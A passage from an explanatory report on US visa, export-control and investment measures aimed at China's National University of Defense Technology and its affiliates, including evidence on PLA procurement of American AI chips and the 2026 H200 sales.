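President Donald Trump restricted this route in May 2020. Proclamation 10043 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the US on student or exchange visas if they had studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. It exempted undergraduates. The State Department did not publish a list of the organisations, but NUDT is a clear example because it is under the Central Military Commission. By September 2020 the department had revoked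 more than 1,000 visas.

The Justice Department also prosecuted researchers already in the United States, including two with ties to NUDT. Zhao Kaikai was studying machine learning at Indiana University when prosecutors charged Zhao with visa fraud in July 2020 for denying military service. The FBI said Zhao had served at NUDT. Guan Lei, a visiting researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, had studied at NUDT. Prosecutors accused Guan of throwing away a damaged hard drive while the FBI was investigating whether Guan had sent sensitive software or data to NUDT.

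In July 2021 the department dropped the charges against Zhao, Guan and three other Chinese researchers. Shortly before, the defence in one of the other cases had obtained a draft report in which FBI analysts questioned whether the visa form made clear what counted as military service. The department said it was acting in the interest of justice after new developments in the cases. No court ruled on whether the five had lied, so the dismissals neither prove nor disprove the accusations. The visa fraud charges concerned false statements, so a conviction would not have shown that anyone had stolen technology.

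The case for the restrictions is strongest for serving officers. An officer who learns machine learning in an American laboratory takes the skill back to an employer whose scientific work is mainly on weapons, and the university cannot control how it is then used. Some PLA scientists hid their affiliation, so their host universities could not judge the risk.

Critics object that the proclamation applies to people based on where they studied rather than what they did. It can cover a former civilian student at NUDT who never served in the military, or a student of civilian engineering at a university that does some defence research. The objection is weak for NUDT's officers, because the military employs them. It is much stronger for civilians, especially those from ordinary universities, who had no reason to think of their degree as a military connection.

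The Biden administration kept the 2020 proclamation, and two Trump administration announcements in 2025 did not repeal it. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the US would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By August, Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

Visa rules based on past affiliation also miss scholars who join NUDT only after working abroad. In 2024, the university sought applicants for a national fund for young scientists overseas, who normally needed a doctorate and experience in a research or teaching post abroad. Its aerospace college invited Chinese citizens to apply through the same fund in a notice on the academic recruitment site AcaBridge. Successful candidates could become officers or civilian staff, with civilian salaries of at least 600,000 yuan (roughly $85,000)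 a year and at least 3 million yuan to start their research. The notice shows how NUDT can bring foreign-trained talent into the military, but the college wanted specialists in aerospace, mechanics and materials, so it does not show how many AI researchers have joined this way.

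## Do US export and investment controls work against NUDT's network?

US export controls on NUDT itself are nearly a complete ban on paper, but the university kept obtaining restricted goods under another name after the US listed it in 2015. The rules are much weaker for companies that share NUDT's technology but have different owners. The best public evidence on AI chips concerns the PLA and Chinese universities in general, and the published findings include no purchase attributed to NUDT.

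### How the Entity List works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations go on it. A majority can add one, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. It does not have to prove that a particular shipment went into a weapon.

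The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) requires sellers to get a licence before they export the items specified in an entry to a listed organisation or transfer them to it within China. Each entry also states how the bureau will treat applications. "Case-by-case review" gives a seller a reasonable chance of a licence, while "presumption of denial" means the bureau will normally refuse.

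NUDT's Entity List entry covers everything subject to US export regulations, including ordinary goods that most Chinese buyers can import freely. It applies whether NUDT is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. A Chinese reseller who lawfully imports an American server and passes it to NUDT without a licence therefore breaks US law, although American officials may never find out.

### NUDT's entry and Phytium's

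The committee listed NUDT in February 2015 along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, NUDT had used American multicore processors, coprocessors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers at these centres. The US government believed that the machines were used for "nuclear explosive activities". The bureau published no evidence for this and at first promised to review licence applications for NUDT and the three centres case by case. The notice's seven other additions, in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, faced a presumption of denial.

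The bureau gave no warning of the listing, arguing that buyers might use the time to stock up, set up aliases or change addresses. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), it reported that NUDT had since still obtained items under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list.

In June 2019 the bureau added an alias and four addresses to NUDT's entry, and license applications under the revised entry face a presumption of denial. The alias may have been a deliberate disguise or just a different rendering of the name, since "Guofang Keji" comes straight from NUDT's Chinese title. All four addresses were in the same district of Changsha as the one already listed, but an exporter who checked only the English name and the exact address could still have missed the match. The notice shows that NUDT bought items despite being listed, but it doesn't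 record what they were, so how much the purchases mattered is unclear.

In April 2021 the bureau listed Phytium, the chip company that grew out of NUDT's processor work, with four more supercomputing centres and two other chip organisations. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for all seven: they had obtained American items for activities that supported China's military, its modernisation or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The notice does not describe Phytium's conduct separately, mention NUDT or cite the origin of Phytium's technology as grounds for the listing.

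Phytium's listing in 2021 also narrowed a gap in the controls. The China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which used a supercomputer with Phytium chips, had been on the Entity List since 1999. Phytium itself was not listed until 2021, so before then the list did not restrict purchases of American goods merely because Phytium was the buyer.

### Controls on AI chips

Unlike the 2015 and 2019 notices, which target NUDT, the controls on advanced AI chips that began in October 2022 apply to China as a whole. They changed little in NUDT's legal position, because sellers already needed a licence to supply it. Their effect on NUDT is indirect, since resellers have fewer chips to pass on if fewer enter China.

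A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access, which lets a Chinese company rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so an NUDT spin-off renting a few dozen would not reach it alone. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears they will end up in China. Certain American-owned customers are exempt from this requirement.

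### The affiliates rule

The Entity List did not traditionally cover a listed organisation's subsidiaries. The bureau changed this in September 2025 with the affiliates rule. The law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations.

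If NUDT owned 30 per cent of an AI company and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin owned another 20 per cent, the affiliates rule would cover the company, because both owners are on the Entity List and together hold 50 per cent. The rule would not cover a company that NUDT professors owned personally, unless those professors were themselves listed, or a company that used NUDT's algorithms but belonged to private investors. Whether it covers Kylin Software likewise depends on who owns the shares, not on who wrote the original code. Phytium is listed under its own name, so the restrictions apply to it with or without the affiliates rule.

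The affiliates rule is not currently in force. It applied for about six weeks before the US suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. For now, according to the law firm Fenwick, the restrictions apply only to listed organisations and addresses.

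Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China announced a matching two-month extension of the suspension of its own measures against certain American companies. The rule's future therefore probably depends on trade negotiations as well as its security value.

### Investment rules

Export controls do not stop Americans from financing Chinese companies. The US outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It bans investment in companies developing certain AI systems, depending on the system's purpose or the computing power used to train it. Investors only have to notify the Treasury of some other AI investments. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.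 That figure does not show how many investments the rule deterred.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act and added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors it covers. NUDT works in both fields, but so do many other Chinese organisations, and the law is not specific to the university.

The Treasury proposed regulations under this law on 22 October 2026. They would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whereas the present rules ban some deals and require only notification of others, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's Associated Press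 report, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, called the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for the second Trump administration. The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December.

The Pentagon names each company on its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a US defence law. A listing does not by itself ban exports or private investment. The Treasury's proposal, however, would bar Americans from investing in a listed company in cases where they would otherwise only have to notify the Treasury.

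An AI company that uses NUDT's technology, but in which NUDT and other listed organisations own no shares, would be in the following position.

| Control | What decides whether it applies | Would it reach this company? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT's Entity List entry | NUDT's names and addresses | No, unless it buys on NUDT's behalf | In force |
| Affiliates rule | At least 50 per cent ownership by listed organisations | No | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
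| AI chip controls | The chip, its destination and the customer's headquarters | Yes, like other Chinese companies | In force |
| Outbound investment rule | The company's technology | Only if its AI meets the criteria for a ban or notification | In force |
| Treasury proposal | Development of any AI system | Yes | Open for comment |
| Pentagon's 1260H list | The Pentagon's decision to name the company | Only if the Pentagon names it | In force |

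The broad rules are better at reaching a spin-off because they apply regardless of its connection to NUDT. They also reach companies that have nothing to do with the military, the problem Kania and Laskai warned about.

The investment rules may have little effect on companies that already work for the PLA, since foreign investment generally disqualifies a firm from such work. The rules could matter more to a young civilian company that takes American money before seeking military customers.

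### Requests, contracts and deliveries

The fullest public review of the PLA's attempts to buy American AI chips comes from WireScreen, a company that analyses data on Chinese business. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) covers more than 3,800 procurement records involving 374 companies, including state-owned enterprises, shell companies and commercial middlemen. Costello, WireScreen's director of strategic affairs, concluded that the controls caused "friction and shortages" but did not stop the military's access to advanced American computing power.

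PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, The Wire China reported. The records are evidence of demand, but they do not show whether any controlled chips arrived. Some of the requests may also predate the controls, since the A100 has needed a licence for China only since October 2022.

A contract award is stronger evidence than a request, but the supplier may still not deliver. In 2022 a company called Sitonholy won an order worth 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong. The Wire China found no record of whether it fulfilled the contract. The Commerce Department restricted Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernisation.

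Costello's published findings mention defence institutions on the Entity List, a description that fits NUDT but also others. Tom's Hardware, summarising a New York Times report on the research, mentioned units that work on simulating nuclear explosions. NUDT was listed for a similar reason, but that does not identify the buyer.

Chinese universities and research institutions acquired at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to the Washington research group C4ADS (2026). The chips were often a small part of a much larger contract, and many suppliers had no established licence to sell Nvidia's products.

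*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS's summary of the procurement findings, lists purchases in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. Changsha is not listed, and none of the named examples is NUDT. NUDT's foreign languages college is in Nanjing, but the summary does not connect it to the chips. One example, four A100s for a state communications institute, is an awarded contract. Another, two A800s and ten gaming cards for Shanghai Maritime University, was still an open tender. Neither an awarded contract nor an open tender shows that the chips were delivered.

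The count of 56 is almost certainly too low, as C4ADS acknowledges, because it covers only about six months and only chips explicitly named in the documents. CNAS, the think tank that published Kania and Laskai's paper, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. If that is roughly right, openly documented university purchases are a tiny part of the traffic.

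Much of that traffic goes through other countries. C4ADS traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In November 2026 the US restricted exports to the chip importer Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies over suspected diversion, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). Restricting middlemen may do more to keep chips from NUDT than changing its own entry again, because a military buyer can use a supplier whose name doesn't arouse suspicion.

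### Does the PLA need American chips?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that greater access to American computing power would probably strengthen China's military AI. One reason is that the PLA tries to buy American chips directly. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. In 2024, a PLA unit sought time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips.

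McFaul and Bresnick also argue that American chips can help the PLA without ever entering a military building, because Chinese companies use them to train AI models that the PLA then adopts.

NUDT researchers have already tested DeepSeek's models. Even if an Entity List entry blocks a shipment of processors to Changsha, the university can still download models that Chinese companies release publicly. Only controls on those companies' computing power could affect this access, and they would also slow the companies' civilian work.

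Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns and does not need them to build its forces. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". The company dismissed the reported purchases as a few dozen second-hand processors.

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but McFaul and Bresnick's evidence does not refute all of it. They say they cannot measure how much the PLA uses American chips, and many of the tenders they reviewed require domestic technology. Huang could be right that the PLA does not depend on Nvidia, even if Nvidia's chips might still give it an advantage. The repeated requests for American products make it hard to believe that PLA researchers see no benefit in them.

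Huang's claim is also weaker on models than on chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose findings The Wire China cited, studied 130 language models released in China from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Since 2024, Chinese companies have moved more of their work to domestic chips.

### Chinese substitutes and the H200

Critics also argue that controls have sped up the development of Chinese replacements. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). If Chinese companies sell the chips instead, they gain the revenue and experience to improve them, and Washington loses leverage.

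NUDT's history only partly supports this argument. Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 used American processors, while Tianhe-3, which NUDT helped to develop after the US listed the university, reportedly used Phytium's. The listing gave NUDT a stronger reason to replace American parts, but by then it had been designing its own processors for years and the project to commercialise them was under way.

The Trump administration loosened controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, by opening a licensing path in December 2025 and moving to case-by-case review in January 2026. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the US. The presumption of denial in NUDT's own Entity List entry still applied, so the university gained no right to buy the chips.

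In July the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the Chinese market by the time larger deliveries began in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

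Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. But in November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing had already restricted imports of American chips to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. At least part of China's shortage of American chips is therefore Beijing's own choice, which makes it harder to judge how much US controls are holding back Chinese buyers, including NUDT.
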